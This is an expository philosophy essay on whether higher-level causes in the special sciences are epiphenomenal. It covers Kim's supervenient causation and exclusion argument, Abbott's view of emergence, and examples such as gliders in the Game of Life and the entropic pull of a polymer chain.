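# Epiphenomenal Causation in the Special Sciences and the Importance of Higher-Level Regularities

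## What does it mean to call a higher-level cause epiphenomenal?

The special sciences are all the sciences other than fundamental physics, including chemistry, biology, psychology and economics. Each describes causes and effects in its own terms. An economist may say that a drought raised the price of grain, though neither event appears in any equation of fundamental physics. Many philosophers who write on the subject are physicalists, who hold that physical facts constitute and fix everything else, including droughts and prices. For decades they have argued about whether events like droughts can be causes if physicalism is true. In 1984 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the doubters the term "epiphenomenal causation", meaning an apparent causal relation between two events that holds only because of an underlying causal process. Jerry Fodor, a founder of functionalism, disagreed with the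 doubters. He held that the special sciences find regularities that are lawful and explanatory however nature implements them.

The difficulty appears when we describe the drought's effects in terms of particles. Water molecules leave the soil faster than rain replaces them, and cells in the wheat lose pressure and stop dividing. Light from the thin ears of grain reaches a farmer's eye, and electrical changes in the farmer's brain lead to a phone call. Weeks later, the pixels on a trader's screen form a higher number. Physical law covers every particle at every moment, and a shortage or a price never pushes an atom that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If the history of the particles is enough to produce the higher number, it is unclear what the drought itself contributes. The drought may be those particle events under a shorter name, it may do nothing, or it may be a cause in some secondary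 sense that needs explaining.

### How the higher level depends on the lower

Physicalists often state the dependence as supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Kim (1982) illustrates this with ethics, where two things with all the same nonmoral properties must also have the same moral properties. The computer scientist Russ Abbott gives a simpler example in *Emergence Explained*, a row of five bits that are each on or off. The lower-level statements are "bit 1 is on", "bit 2 is on" and so on, and the higher-level statement is "an even number of bits are on". The truth values of the five lower-level statements determine whether the higher-level statement is true. But knowing that an even number of bits are on isn't enough to work out which ones, because this is true of 16 of the 32 possible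 rows.

If we leave bit 3 out of the base, supervenience fails. Suppose the other four bits are on. The four remaining lower-level statements are true whether bit 3 is on or off, but the count is five if it is on and four if it is off. Similarly, two sacks of wheat can match atom for atom and fetch different prices, since a price depends on harvests, buyers and contracts elsewhere, so the base must include much of the world outside the sack. Post makes a similar point about honeybees in *Review of Jaegwon Kim, Supervenience and Mind*. A sick bee dances directions to a spot that no bee has visited, and by luck the right nectar is there. Post argues that the physical properties and relations of the dance do not determine that the dance is correct. The base must also include the condition of the flowers at that spot.

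Supervenience means that one set of facts fixes another. This is a weak claim, because it doesn't explain why. Abbott imagines an infinite row of bits in which only the prime-numbered ones are on. That simple fact supervenes on the complete list of bits and on no smaller part of it, and someone reading through the list could easily miss it. Even a believer in strong emergence, the appearance at a higher level of causal powers or forces that fundamental physics doesn't fix, can accept a form of supervenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, such a believer typically holds that the same base always brings the same higher-level properties, but only because extra laws of nature connect the two. Physicalists want the connection to hold without extra laws.

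The closer tie they usually have in mind is realization. A physical state realizes a higher-level property when, on that occasion, being in the state constitutes having the property, and the state is then called the realizer. The idea fits functional properties especially well. A functional property is defined by its typical causes and effects, not by what its bearer is made of. On the functionalist account, pain is the state that bodily injury causes and that in turn causes groaning and a search for help. In humans, some process in the nervous system plays that role. Money is whatever people accept in payment, whether silver, paper or an entry in a bank's computer.

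Silver and paper also illustrate multiple realizability, the possibility that one higher-level property has many physically different realizers. Fodor's examples, which Abbott quotes, include mountains, which are made of all sorts of stuff and still support generalizations in geology, and mousetraps, whose job is "live mouse in, dead mouse out" by any mechanism. A property can be multiply realizable without being functional. For example, having an even number of bits on has sixteen realizers in a row of five bits, but its definition mentions no causes or effects. Not every biological function fits the definition just given, either. Post points out that a heart too damaged to pump anything is still a heart, because a history of natural selection in which earlier hearts pumped blood makes it one.

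### What reductionism claims

"Reductionism" is the name of several theses, and a person can hold one and reject another. In philosophy of science, it is often a thesis about theories. McIntyre (2002), in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*, cites Ernest Nagel's 1961 account as the classic source. On that account, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's. Since the two theories use different words, the derivation needs bridge principles that connect their terms. The textbook case is the gas law. Mechanics applied to N molecules in a volume V gives PV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩, where P is the pressure and ⟨E⟩ is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. "Temperature" does not occur in that equation, but adding the bridge principle ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT, where T is temperature and k is a constant, gives PV = NkT. A reduction of economics in this style would need a comparable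 principle for "price", and the main reason to doubt that anyone will find one is that so many different things can realize a price.

The physicist Steven Weinberg discusses other theses in his essay "Reductionism Redux", which Abbott quotes at length. One, which he calls petty reductionism, is the doctrine that things behave as they do because of the properties of their constituents. A diamond, for example, is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. Weinberg does not think this doctrine is worth a fierce defence, and he suspects that it has run its course in particle physics. A quark inside a proton, examined closely, is surrounded by a cloud of other particles, some of which briefly bind into protons, so "composed of" no longer has a precise meaning.

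Weinberg's main concern is grand reductionism, the thesis that nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, to which all other scientific laws reduce in some sense, with allowance for initial conditions and historical accidents. On this view, the general theories of air, water and radiation are deeper than the theory of thunderstorms because the theory of thunderstorms is in principle a mathematical consequence of them. Weinberg adds that deeper does not mean more useful. Because the thesis only claims that this derivation is possible in principle, it is compatible with the position of Philip Anderson, another physicist, who accepted that one set of fundamental laws controls all matter but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. The allowance for accidents also covers a lot, since no law by itself implies that the rains failed in a given valley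 in a given year.

Kim is concerned with events and properties more than with theories. In *Critical Notice of Jaegwon Kim's Supervenience and Mind*, Trenton Merricks (1995) observes that Kim does not distinguish between reducing a mental event to a physical one and identifying the two. Nonreductive physicalism denies reduction in roughly this sense. It holds that everything is physically realized but that higher-level properties are not identical to physical ones. Its defenders can agree with Weinberg about diamonds, and in principle about thunderstorms. Abbott suggests that supervenience corresponds more or less to petty reductionism, but supervenience is weaker because, unlike petty reductionism, it does not imply that a thing can be explained by its parts.

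### Three uses of one word

"Epiphenomenal" also has more than one meaning. In the philosophy of mind it usually describes an effect that has no effects of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* gives the standard example: a process in the nervous system causes both the pain and the wince, and the pain causes nothing. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out one consequence of this drastic view, which is that if pains have no physical effects, then either pains do not cause people's beliefs that they are in pain, or those beliefs have no physical effects either. Someone who took the same view of grain prices would have to say that a drought raises the price but the price makes no difference to what anyone eats.

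Kim applied the word "epiphenomenal" to a relation between events. For example, an infection produces both a rash on Monday and a fever on Wednesday. Because the rash regularly comes before the fever, an observer who didn't know about the infection might think the rash caused the fever. The causal process and the regularity are both real, and the observer is wrong only in thinking that one symptom causes the next. In this usage, an epiphenomenal rash can still have effects of its own, such as itching.

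Abbott's definition is the mildest of the three. He defines an epiphenomenon as a phenomenon that people can describe in terms that do not depend on what underlies it. Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a fluid, is an epiphenomenon of collisions with molecules, and observers described it accurately before anyone understood the collisions. Abbott compares an epiphenomenon to a software specification, which states what a program must do but not how. The comparison is imperfect because a specification can exist without a program that meets it, while an epiphenomenon is always an epiphenomenon of something. By this definition, nearly everything the special sciences study is epiphenomenal, including the price of grain, and calling something epiphenomenal does not imply that it is causally idle. Abbott treats "epiphenomenal" and "emergent" as synonyms.

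### What Kim meant in 1984

*Epiphenomenal and supervenient causation* (Kim 1984, reprinted in *Supervenience and Mind*, 1993) begins with Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American theologian, who taught that God creates the world anew at every moment. If Edwards is right, each momentary stage of a table is a separate creation, and the table's existence a moment ago does not cause it to exist now. The stages resemble one another because God follows a settled method. Edwards compared them to images in a mirror. An image seems to last, but new rays of light constantly replace it with another, and no image produces the next.

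Kim counted macrocausation, causation among the large-scale events of ordinary life and the special sciences, as epiphenomenal too. He proposed that when an event A seems to cause an event B, A supervenes on a micro-level event A\*, B supervenes on a micro-level event B\*, and A\* causes B\*. On his account, the causal relation between A and B consists in this arrangement, which he calls supervenient causation. The drought causes the price rise because the physical events that fix the drought cause the physical events that fix the price.

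Calling macrocausation epiphenomenal could be read as discrediting it or as defending it, and the mirror analogy suggests the first reading. An earlier mirror image does nothing to a later one, so if the drought is related to the price as one image is to another, the drought does nothing to the price. But the analogy is incomplete. Light causes a mirror image, and the image is separate from the light. The particles do not cause the drought in that way, because the drought consists in their condition over those months. If someone blocks the light from the glass, the image disappears while the lamp stays on, but nobody could remove the drought while leaving all the particles of the valley as they are.

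Contemporary and later commentary mostly favours the gentler reading. McLaughlin (1983), in *Event Supervenience and Supervenient Causation*, took Kim to be explaining how causal transactions between macro-events depend on transactions between micro-events, which is an odd thing to explain if one thinks that macro-events do not enter into causal transactions. McIntyre quotes another of Kim's papers from 1984, according to which supervenience recognizes the primacy of the physical without committing us to the stronger claims of reductionism, and "says nothing about how successful we shall be in identifying causes". In the terms of Gallow's *The Emergence of Causation*, the Kim of 1984 looks like a causal reductionist, someone who thinks that the causal relation between Zimbabwe's monetary policy and its hyperinflation reduces in principle to causal influence among the particles realizing those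 events. Gallow distinguishes this position from the denial that there are any high-level causal relations.

But Merricks quotes Kim as also saying in the paper that "causal relations that resist microreduction must be considered 'causal danglers'", loose ends that are a problem for a physicalist. So for Kim macrocausation was real only if it reduced to microcausation, and in 1984 he seems to have expected that it would.

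Abbott says in a footnote that Kim used the term "denigratingly", and adds that he thinks no less of such interactions for being epiphenomenal. This description is unfair to Kim's 1984 paper but fits his later work better, and Abbott cites Kim's writing from 1993, the year of the collection. By then Kim had argued that a physical event with a sufficient physical cause leaves no room for a distinct higher-level one, and had adopted the maxim that to be real is to have causal powers. Merricks cites these principles from pages after 230 of the collection, whereas the 1984 paper runs from page 92 to page 108. A reader with the later principles in mind will take "epiphenomenal" as dismissive. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, identifies a supposed tension at the centre of the later argument, between "horizontal" causation, from one event to the next, and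 "vertical" determination of each event from below. The 1984 account had used the vertical relation to explain the horizontal one.

Whether higher-level events are causes is a separate question from whether higher-level regularities matter. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, and sailors are wise to heed it, although it does not cause the storm. Conversely, a drought may cause a price rise one year even if no dependable law links droughts to prices, because in other years governments release stored grain or foreign wheat arrives. As Abbott presents it, functionalism is mainly the thesis that higher-level regularities are significant in their own right, whether or not they are epiphenomenal. Kim's arguments are mainly about causes, so someone could accept them all and still want an economist's forecast of grain prices.

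## How can a force-like effect be epiphenomenal and still lawful?

Biologists speak of selection pressure and economists of market forces, but neither is a fundamental force of physics. In *Emergence Explained*, Abbott argues that all such force-like effects are epiphenomenal, and that functionalists have no reason to object to this. The argument has five steps.

1. Physicists recognise a small, fixed number of fundamental forces: gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces. (Weinberg won a Nobel Prize for work that unified two of them, so some would count three.) Abbott doubts that Fodor would disagree with Weinberg about this.
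2. Any force-like effect in a special science therefore either reduces to the fundamental forces or is a new force of nature, which would be strong emergence.
3. We can dismiss strong emergence.
4. So every force-like effect in a special science reduces to the fundamental forces, and any causing that it seems to do is epiphenomenal.
5. Functionalists claim that higher-level regularities are lawful and important. Lower-level interactions implement those regularities, but this makes them no less lawful and no less important.

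Abbott is firm about step 2 ("There is no third way"). His example of what step 3 excludes is vitalism, the old doctrine that living things contain a force that lifeless chemicals lack. But he sets strong emergence aside without refuting it. He thinks a new force that obeyed the conservation laws would count as an extension of physics, though nobody has seen one. He cannot currently imagine a force that violated those laws. He adds that no one takes strong emergence seriously, and cites the philosopher Mark Bedau.

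This overstates the agreement. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, objects to strong emergence mainly because the evidence is missing. He finds no role for it in contemporary science, and says that its defenders keep returning to one example, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's decades-old explanation of consciousness. Yet he grants that consciousness might turn out to be strongly emergent. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Abbott (2013) quotes in *Abstractions and Implementations*, thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, notes that many large-scale things seem to be distinct from the small-scale configurations they depend on and to have effects of their own, so she thinks it worth asking how both could be true. Step 3 is therefore open to dispute for consciousness. It is much safer for prices and populations,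 since hardly anyone thinks that a wheat shortage adds a term to the equations of motion.

### A pull that comes from counting

A polymer, a long molecule made up of repeated links, exerts a force that is real but not fundamental. In the simplest model, the chain has N rigid links of length b, and each link can point in any direction, independently of its neighbours. Suppose first that there are only four links and that each can point only left or right. The two ends coincide in six arrangements, those with two links pointing each way, while only one arrangement stretches the chain fully to the right. Collisions with the surrounding molecules keep shuffling the links, so the ends are together six times as often as the chain is fully stretched to the right, though nothing draws the ends toward each other.

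In three dimensions, the number of arrangements that put one end at a given point a distance R from the other is proportional to exp(−3R²/2Nb²), as long as R is well short of the full length Nb. The chain's entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the logarithm of that number, so pulling the ends apart lowers the entropy by 3kR²/2Nb². Turning a link costs no energy in this model. The force that holds the ends apart must therefore equal the temperature T times the rate at which entropy falls as R grows:

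F = 3kTR/(Nb²)

Suppose a chain has 100 links, each 1 nanometre long, and its ends are a distance R of 5 nanometres apart at 300 kelvin. Then kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the top of the fraction is 6.2 × 10⁻²⁹, and the bottom is 10⁻¹⁶. The chain pulls with a force of 6.2 × 10⁻¹³ newtons (about 0.6 piconewtons). This is a little less than the weight of a red blood cell, and experimenters can measure it by holding a single molecule between tiny beads. The pull is also lawful, since it doubles when R doubles and rises by a tenth when the temperature rises from 300 to 330 kelvin, whereas a steel spring gets slightly weaker as it warms.

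No fundamental force has this formula. Each tug on the bead is electromagnetic, because atoms push and pull on one another through their charges. But electric charge does not appear in the equation, and two chemically different chains with the same N and b pull equally hard. This fits Abbott's definition of an epiphenomenon, because a physicist can describe the pull without describing the underlying collisions.

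The law has limits. At a separation of 100 nanometres, where the chain is straight, the formula gives about 12 piconewtons, but a real chain resists far more strongly because stretching it further has to deform its chemical bonds. Following the physicist Robert Laughlin, Abbott says that higher-level laws like this one hold only within certain ranges of size, speed and temperature, just as ice is rigid only until it melts. He thinks this restricts where a law applies but doesn't make it less important.

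### Gliders and the rules beneath them

Abbott's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It consists of an infinite grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each step, all cells update at once according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. A cell that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. These rules play the part of fundamental physics and determine everything that happens on the grid.

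A glider is a pattern of five cells. Here are four steps in its life, with # for a cell that is on:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At step 0, the topmost cell has only one neighbour on, so it turns off. The cell at the left end of the second row has three, so it turns on. At every step, two cells turn off and two others turn on, and at step 4 the original shape reappears one cell to the right and one cell down.

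The pattern law is therefore that an undisturbed glider moves one cell along the diagonal every four steps. We only need to divide 400 by 4 to predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 cells further right and 100 further down. Using the cell rules instead would mean checking the 25 cells in and around the glider at each step, or 10,000 cells in total, and counting eight neighbours for each. Both methods give the same answer because the cell rules imply the pattern law, even though they do not mention gliders. The same rules hold everywhere on the grid, so anyone who has checked the four steps above can be sure of all the later ones.

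The pattern law fails when patterns collide. Bedau notes that two gliders meeting at right angles may destroy each other or produce a new glider, and Abbott adds that small differences in how two patterns meet usually lead to quite different results. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes an "eater", a pattern that consumes a glider in four steps and then repairs itself. If an eater lies in the glider's path, the pattern law predicts a glider where there is none, while the cell rules remain correct. Dennett concludes that generalizations at this level need a clause such as "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches".

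In the Game of Life, we can give an exact condition that guarantees nothing interferes with the glider. No influence crosses the grid faster than one cell per step, and in 400 steps the glider travels 100 cells diagonally. If every other cell within 510 cells of the starting point is off at the start, nothing can reach the glider in time, and the prediction is certain. An economist who adds "other things being equal" to a law about prices cannot give a comparable figure.

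Some regularities on the grid have no short cut like the pattern law. Bedau calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if one can derive it from the complete small-scale facts, but only by simulating the small-scale events one step at a time. The position of a lone glider after 400 steps is not weakly emergent, because one can calculate it from the pattern law without simulation. The R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, spreads and throws off gliders for 1,103 steps before it settles into still and blinking patterns. Its fate is weakly emergent because, according to Bedau, the only way to find it out is to run the game. Weak emergence requires no new powers, so it does not conflict with step 3.

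Bedau also changes the rules slightly and finds new large-scale laws. If a cell stays on only when exactly three neighbours are on, rather than two or three, every starting layout quickly shrinks to a few isolated patterns that stand still or blink. If a cell comes on or stays on only when exactly two neighbours are on, disorder spreads across the grid from almost any start. He learned both laws by watching many runs, much as people learn that rocks break windows. So a regularity can depend entirely on the cells and still be reliable enough to count as a law, even when nobody has derived it from the cell rules.

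### What a description in terms of cells leaves out

Patterns in the Game of Life can also compute. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and other patterns can act as logic gates on those signals. Conway proved that a suitable layout makes a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. Dennett cites the science writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were one millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

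Dennett points out that if the machine is playing chess, an observer who knows this can predict the next configuration by working out White's best move instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. This prediction is riskier than the calculation, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every cell, whether or not anyone has found that description.

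In *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions* (2007), Abbott writes that someone who replaces all talk of Game of Life patterns with talk of cells has a "reductionist blind spot". The cell rules account for every change on the grid, but a description in terms of cells does not include Turing machines, so it cannot state any law about them. *Emergence Explained* illustrates this with a story about anthropologists who study a tribe whose faces are Game of Life grids. They work out the cell rules, which account for every light on the face of a girl called Hacka, but go home without learning that she has programmed herself to be a Turing machine.

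The story shows that the anthropologists lacked a concept, not that the cells left anything undecided. Someone who had the full record of Hacka's cells and knew what a Turing machine is could, with enough patience, work out what she was doing. Reductionists can accept that a person might have all the physical facts and still lack a concept. At a 2012 workshop that Abbott discusses in his later paper, Weinberg himself remarked that a person could follow every particle in a glass of water and still miss the idea of its temperature.

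Abbott also claims that the laws of Turing machines are logically independent of the Game of Life, and offers this as a counterexample to Weinberg's denial that there are autonomous laws of weather. The laws are independent, since mathematicians can prove them without knowing about the game. But they are mathematical theorems that would hold in any universe, whereas a law about thunderstorms could have been false. To show that the weather is autonomous in the same way, Abbott would need to distinguish between the part of meteorology that follows from definitions and the part that describes how air and water behave. The second part seems to be the sort of thing Weinberg expects physics to explain.

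The later paper comes close to accepting this. Weinberg told the workshop that the angles of a triangle drawn on paper add up to 180 degrees because gravity at the Earth's surface is too weak to curve space much. Abbott takes him to mean that physics determines where a theorem applies but its proof belongs to geometry, and on this reading the two men hardly disagree.

### Reasoning from the top down

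Facts about a higher level can also reveal facts about the level below, which Abbott calls downward entailment. His best example is the halting problem. Suppose there were a general procedure for deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which reads a program's text and checks whether that program would stop if run on its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Run on its own text, it would stop if and only if it did not stop, so there can be no such procedure.

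A Turing machine can run any program, and the Game of Life can contain any Turing machine. A general procedure for deciding whether a starting layout will ever settle into an unchanging or repeating state would therefore also solve the halting problem. The reduction needs something like a counter that keeps growing while the program runs, because otherwise the cells of a program caught in a loop would repeat even though the program never stops. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, no such procedure exists. Abbott remarks that it is not at all clear how hard it would be to prove this impossibility directly from the cell rules.

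The limit is only that no single method can answer the question for every layout over unlimited time. Anyone can work out the state of any cell after 400 steps, and many layouts are easy to judge, such as a square of four cells, which never changes. Turing machines help us discover this fact about the cell rules, but they don't cause it. The proof requires only that such machines are possible, so the conclusion would hold on a grid where none had ever existed. Abbott agrees that this is not causation. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems*, a general paper that takes up his Turing machine example, describes downward entailment as formal reasoning at the higher level that supervenience then connects to the lower level.

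### Are forces the right thing to count?

Steps 1 and 2 assume that forces are all that fundamental physics contributes. The polymer already makes this doubtful, since its pull depends on the number of arrangements as well as on the forces between atoms. Degeneracy pressure is a harder case for the assumption. No two electrons can occupy the same quantum state, so when many of them share a small volume, most have to take states of high momentum, and they press outward even at absolute zero. The pressure is (ħ²/5m)(3π²)^(2/3) n^(5/3), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m is the electron mass and n is the number of electrons per cubic metre. Copper has about 8.5 × 10²⁸ mobile electrons per cubic metre, which gives 38 billion pascals, or nearly 380,000 times atmospheric pressure. The same effect supports white dwarf stars against their own gravity.

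This pressure is not one of the four fundamental forces, and its formula does not include the electron's charge. If electrons could share states, the pressure would vanish at absolute zero, even though the four forces would be the same. Abbott could reply that electrons push electromagnetically on whatever confines them. That is true of each push, but it doesn't explain why the total is so large.

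Centrifugal force raises a different difficulty because it follows an exact law, mv²/r, but exists only relative to a turning frame of reference, and no object exerts it. Suppose a 70-kilogram passenger rides in a car that takes a bend of 50 metres' radius at 15 metres per second. In the car's frame, an outward force of 315 newtons presses the passenger against the door. An observer on the pavement would find no outward force, because the door is pushing inward on a body that would otherwise travel in a straight line.

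So "reduces to the fundamental forces" should perhaps read "follows from fundamental laws and states". The laws would then include the rule about electrons, and the states would include the arrangement of the chain and the motion of the car. Abbott has reason to accept this change, since he insists that nobody could derive human anatomy from physics and chemistry alone, because it also depends on the environments in which our ancestors evolved. The change also makes step 2 safer. Strong emergence by definition covers any power or force that fundamental physics does not fix, so every effect is either fixed by fundamental physics or strongly emergent. But the argument then rests on the physicalist assumption that fundamental facts fix all the others, rather than on the number of forces. Most people in this debate already share that assumption.

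### From no new force to no causal power

Abbott goes further than step 4 when he says that gliders are "causally powerless". His reasons are that only the rules turn cells on and off, and that a run goes the same way whether or not anyone notices the gliders in it. The second reason proves little, because noticing the cells makes no difference to the run either. A better test is to remove the glider by switching off its five cells, which does change the rest of the run.

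Bedau reaches the opposite conclusion about the same grid. He describes a glider gun, a pattern that fires a new glider every 46 steps, and considers one cell in the gliders' path. Each passing glider turns the cell on for four steps, and it then stays off until the next glider arrives. Bedau says that the gun clearly causes this rhythm. In his view, the gun is just its cells, and its causal power is just the sum of theirs over space and time, so the gun and its cells cannot compete as causes.

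Abbott and Bedau accept the same rules, and both think that the pattern is nothing over and above the cells. Abbott infers that the pattern does nothing, since the underlying phenomena do all the acting, whereas Bedau infers that it does whatever the cells do. If the glider is those cells in that arrangement, Bedau's inference is better. The evening star is Venus, so it would be odd to say that Venus reflects sunlight but the evening star does not. Abbott's inference works only if the glider is distinct from the cells, but he defines an epiphenomenon as another way of perceiving the same state of affairs, so the two cannot be distinct.

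Bedau has a further reason to credit the gun. He imagines a messy layout that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders and then stops. The history of its cells fully explains those six. The gun's cells have a history too, but because it is a gun, it would have fired the same stream even if something had destroyed the first six gliders, and so would many other layouts that count as guns. This reason goes beyond identity and toward difference-making, the view that a cause is a factor whose presence or absence changes whether the effect occurs.

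In *Downward Causation*, the physicist Sean Carroll accepts something close to Abbott's premises but not the conclusion about causes. The equations for atoms and forces form a closed set, with as many equations as unknowns, so no further influence can be added from a higher level. Carroll still counts temperature and human choices as real, and accepts mental states as causes within the vocabulary of psychology. He thinks problems arise only when people mix vocabularies, for example by asking what effect a feeling has on a proton. This view would count against Bedau's formulation, since a gun and a single cell belong to different vocabularies, but it doesn't support the claim that gliders are powerless.

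The absence of a new force therefore implies the absence of causal power only if causing something means exerting a fundamental force. Few people use "cause" that way outside this debate. Someone who cuts a chandelier's rope causes the chandelier to fall, even though gravity was pulling on it just as hard before the cut.

### Abbott's later version

In his 2013 paper, Abbott keeps the physics but adopts the vocabulary of software, which separates an abstraction, such as a paragraph in a word processor, from the code that implements it. In *The reductionist blind spot*, Abbott (2009) says the key link between levels is "implements", not "is composed of". Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) have since taken up the comparison with computing in *Software in the natural world*, which characterises large-scale processes by what they can compute.

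The 2013 paper also explains more fully how an epiphenomenal regularity can be lawful. When a rock breaks a window, Abbott says, electromagnetic forces between atoms do the breaking. He calls the apparent interaction between rock and window a quasi-interaction. Such regularities depend on how the objects happen to be implemented in nature, and they have many exceptions, including toughened glass and the foam rocks used in films.

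Abstract interactions, by contrast, follow from the definitions of the things involved. The principle that markets always clear, meaning that prices adjust until supply equals demand, follows from how economists define prices, supply, demand and the behaviour of an ideal trader. Abbott points out that real labour markets often fail to clear, partly because employers are reluctant to cut wages, so people implement the ideal trader imperfectly. Similarly, counting arrangements proves the polymer formula for any chain whose links turn freely, but experiment has to establish that a particular molecule is such a chain. Laws of this kind are certain because they follow from definitions, but applying them to nature requires checking that something implements those definitions.

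In *Emergence Explained*, Abbott only set aside the possibility of strong emergence, but now he also recommends that philosophers retire the category. He argues that phenomena that once looked inexplicable have only led physicists to enlarge physics. His examples are dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, and nuclear fusion. Fusion is a better example than dark energy, because small nuclei combine into a larger one and energy appears that earlier science could not have explained. Dark energy, as Abbott describes it, is a property of space itself. It does not appear when matter reaches a certain level of organisation, as a life force was supposed to, so its acceptance tells us little about whether a life force could exist.

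Abbott accepts two senses of causation. Physical causation, a notion he takes from the philosopher Phil Dowe, is an exchange of a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum, and Abbott finds it only at the lowest level of physics. Interventionist causation is a form of difference-making, in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The rock causes the window to break in the interventionist sense but not in the physical one. This position is milder than the view that all epiphenomena are causally powerless, but Abbott is still inclined to be strict about what counts as a cause. He would deny that flipping a switch causes a light to go on, because the flip has no direct connection with the light and would do nothing if the power were off. By the same reasoning, striking a match would not cause a flame, since the flame also needs oxygen.

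Abbott is strictest about downward causation, the idea that a whole can act on its own parts, which he calls a zombie idea because it keeps coming back. The standard example is Sperry's wheel rolling downhill. Suppose the wheel's radius is 0.3 metres and an atom on its rim is touching the slope. After half a turn, the atom will be 0.6 metres from the slope and 0.94 metres further along. We can work this out from the geometry of a rolling circle without mentioning forces between atoms. Abbott says the wheel's shape entails the atom's path but does not cause it. The entailment holds only while electromagnetic forces keep the wheel together.

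Abbott's reason is that a shape is an abstraction, and abstractions cannot push anything. That is fair for shapes, but a particular wheel is not an abstraction. It has mass and momentum, and it loses some of that momentum when it hits a kerb. Likewise, a 0.2-kilogram rock moving at 10 metres per second carries 2 kilogram-metres per second of momentum and passes some of it to the glass. By the standard Abbott borrows from Dowe, that looks like physical causation between everyday objects. He could answer that exchanges between atoms already account for all of the momentum, so the rock as a whole adds nothing. That would be a version of Kim's exclusion argument, which Abbott cites in the same paper as the reason downward causation seems incoherent.

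## How does Kim argue that higher-level causes do no work of their own?

In 1984, Kim explained the causal relation between two higher-level events by a causal relation between the physical events that fix them. He later concluded that this leaves the higher-level events with nothing to do unless they simply are physical events. He published the mature argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and revised it in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). His topic was the mind, and philosophers disagree about whether the argument also applies to droughts and prices. Suppose, then, that someone burns a finger, feels pain and winces. Most people would say that the pain caused the wince. Kim argued that a nonreductive physicalist cannot say this, because it conflicts with five other claims:

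1. Supervenience: anyone in pain is in some physical state that guarantees the pain.
2. Causal closure: every physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
3. The exclusion principle: an event with one sufficient cause has no other distinct cause at that time, genuine overdetermination aside.
4. No systematic overdetermination: pains and physical causes do not regularly overdetermine their effects, as two marksmen overdetermine a death when both their bullets strike fatally at once.
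5. Distinctness: being in pain is not identical to any physical property.

As Marras and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, Kim thought that every nonreductive physicalist was committed to supervenience, closure and distinctness. He regarded the exclusion principle as a general truth about causation.

Causal closure means that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Kim refused to assume the stronger claim that physical events have only physical causes, because it would rule out effects of the mind on the body before the argument began. In *The chances of higher-level causation*, Kertész (2019) considers support for closure from the conservation of energy, the reduction of other forces to the fundamental ones, and physiology. This support is empirical, so a surprising result from an experiment on nerve cells could still overturn the premise.

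### From the pain to the wince

The argument has two stages. Suppose the pain does cause the wince. A wince is itself a higher-level event, since many combinations of muscle movements count as wincing. By supervenience, this wince has a physical base, say a contraction of the muscles around the eyes. The wince now seems to have two explanations. The pain caused it, and the muscles contracted, which is enough for a wince whatever happened beforehand. Kim thought these explanations compete, and that the natural way to reconcile them is to say that the pain causes the wince by causing the contraction. So a mental event can cause another higher-level event only by causing that event's physical base.

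Campbell denies that the two answers compete, and Marras and Yli-Vakkuri do not see why they should. A bronze statue is horse-shaped because of how its metal is arranged and also because a sculptor shaped it that way, and these explanations are easy to reconcile. But Kim's conclusion is plausible even if the answers do not compete, because no one can make a person wince without changing the face, or cure a headache without changing the nervous system.

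The second stage concerns the contraction, which is a physical event. By closure, it has a sufficient physical cause at the time of the pain, presumably the neural process that realizes the pain. By distinctness, the pain is not that process. The exclusion principle allows both to cause the contraction only if this is a case of genuine overdetermination. It is not, so at most one of them is a cause. Closure requires a physical cause, so the pain does not cause the contraction. Since the pain could cause the wince only by causing the contraction, it does not cause the wince either. The same reasoning applies to any pain and any effect, so a mental event can cause something only if it is identical to a physical event.

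Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out a gap in this reasoning, since the distinctness claim is about properties and the exclusion principle is about events. Even if the property of being in pain differs from every neural property, a particular pain could still be the same event as a particular neural process. Without a further premise, the argument only shows that any pain with effects is a neural event, which the philosopher Donald Davidson had already claimed in 1970. Kim filled the gap with his own theory of events, in which an event is an object having a property at a time, so different properties make different events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reply that this begs the question, because Davidson and Fodor, who founded nonreductive physicalism, both held that one event can have a mental and a physical property.

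They add that Kim's theory of events fits badly with the exclusion principle. Brutus killed Caesar and, in doing so, murdered him. A soldier can kill without murdering, so killing and murdering are different properties, and on Kim's theory the killing and the murder are two simultaneous events. The two events share many effects, such as Caesar's funeral. But they do not overdetermine the funeral, because the murder could not have occurred without the killing. The exclusion principle therefore implies that they are one event. Kim could answer that only certain "constitutive" properties mark out events. He would then have to say which properties those are, and he once suggested that mental properties might not be among them.

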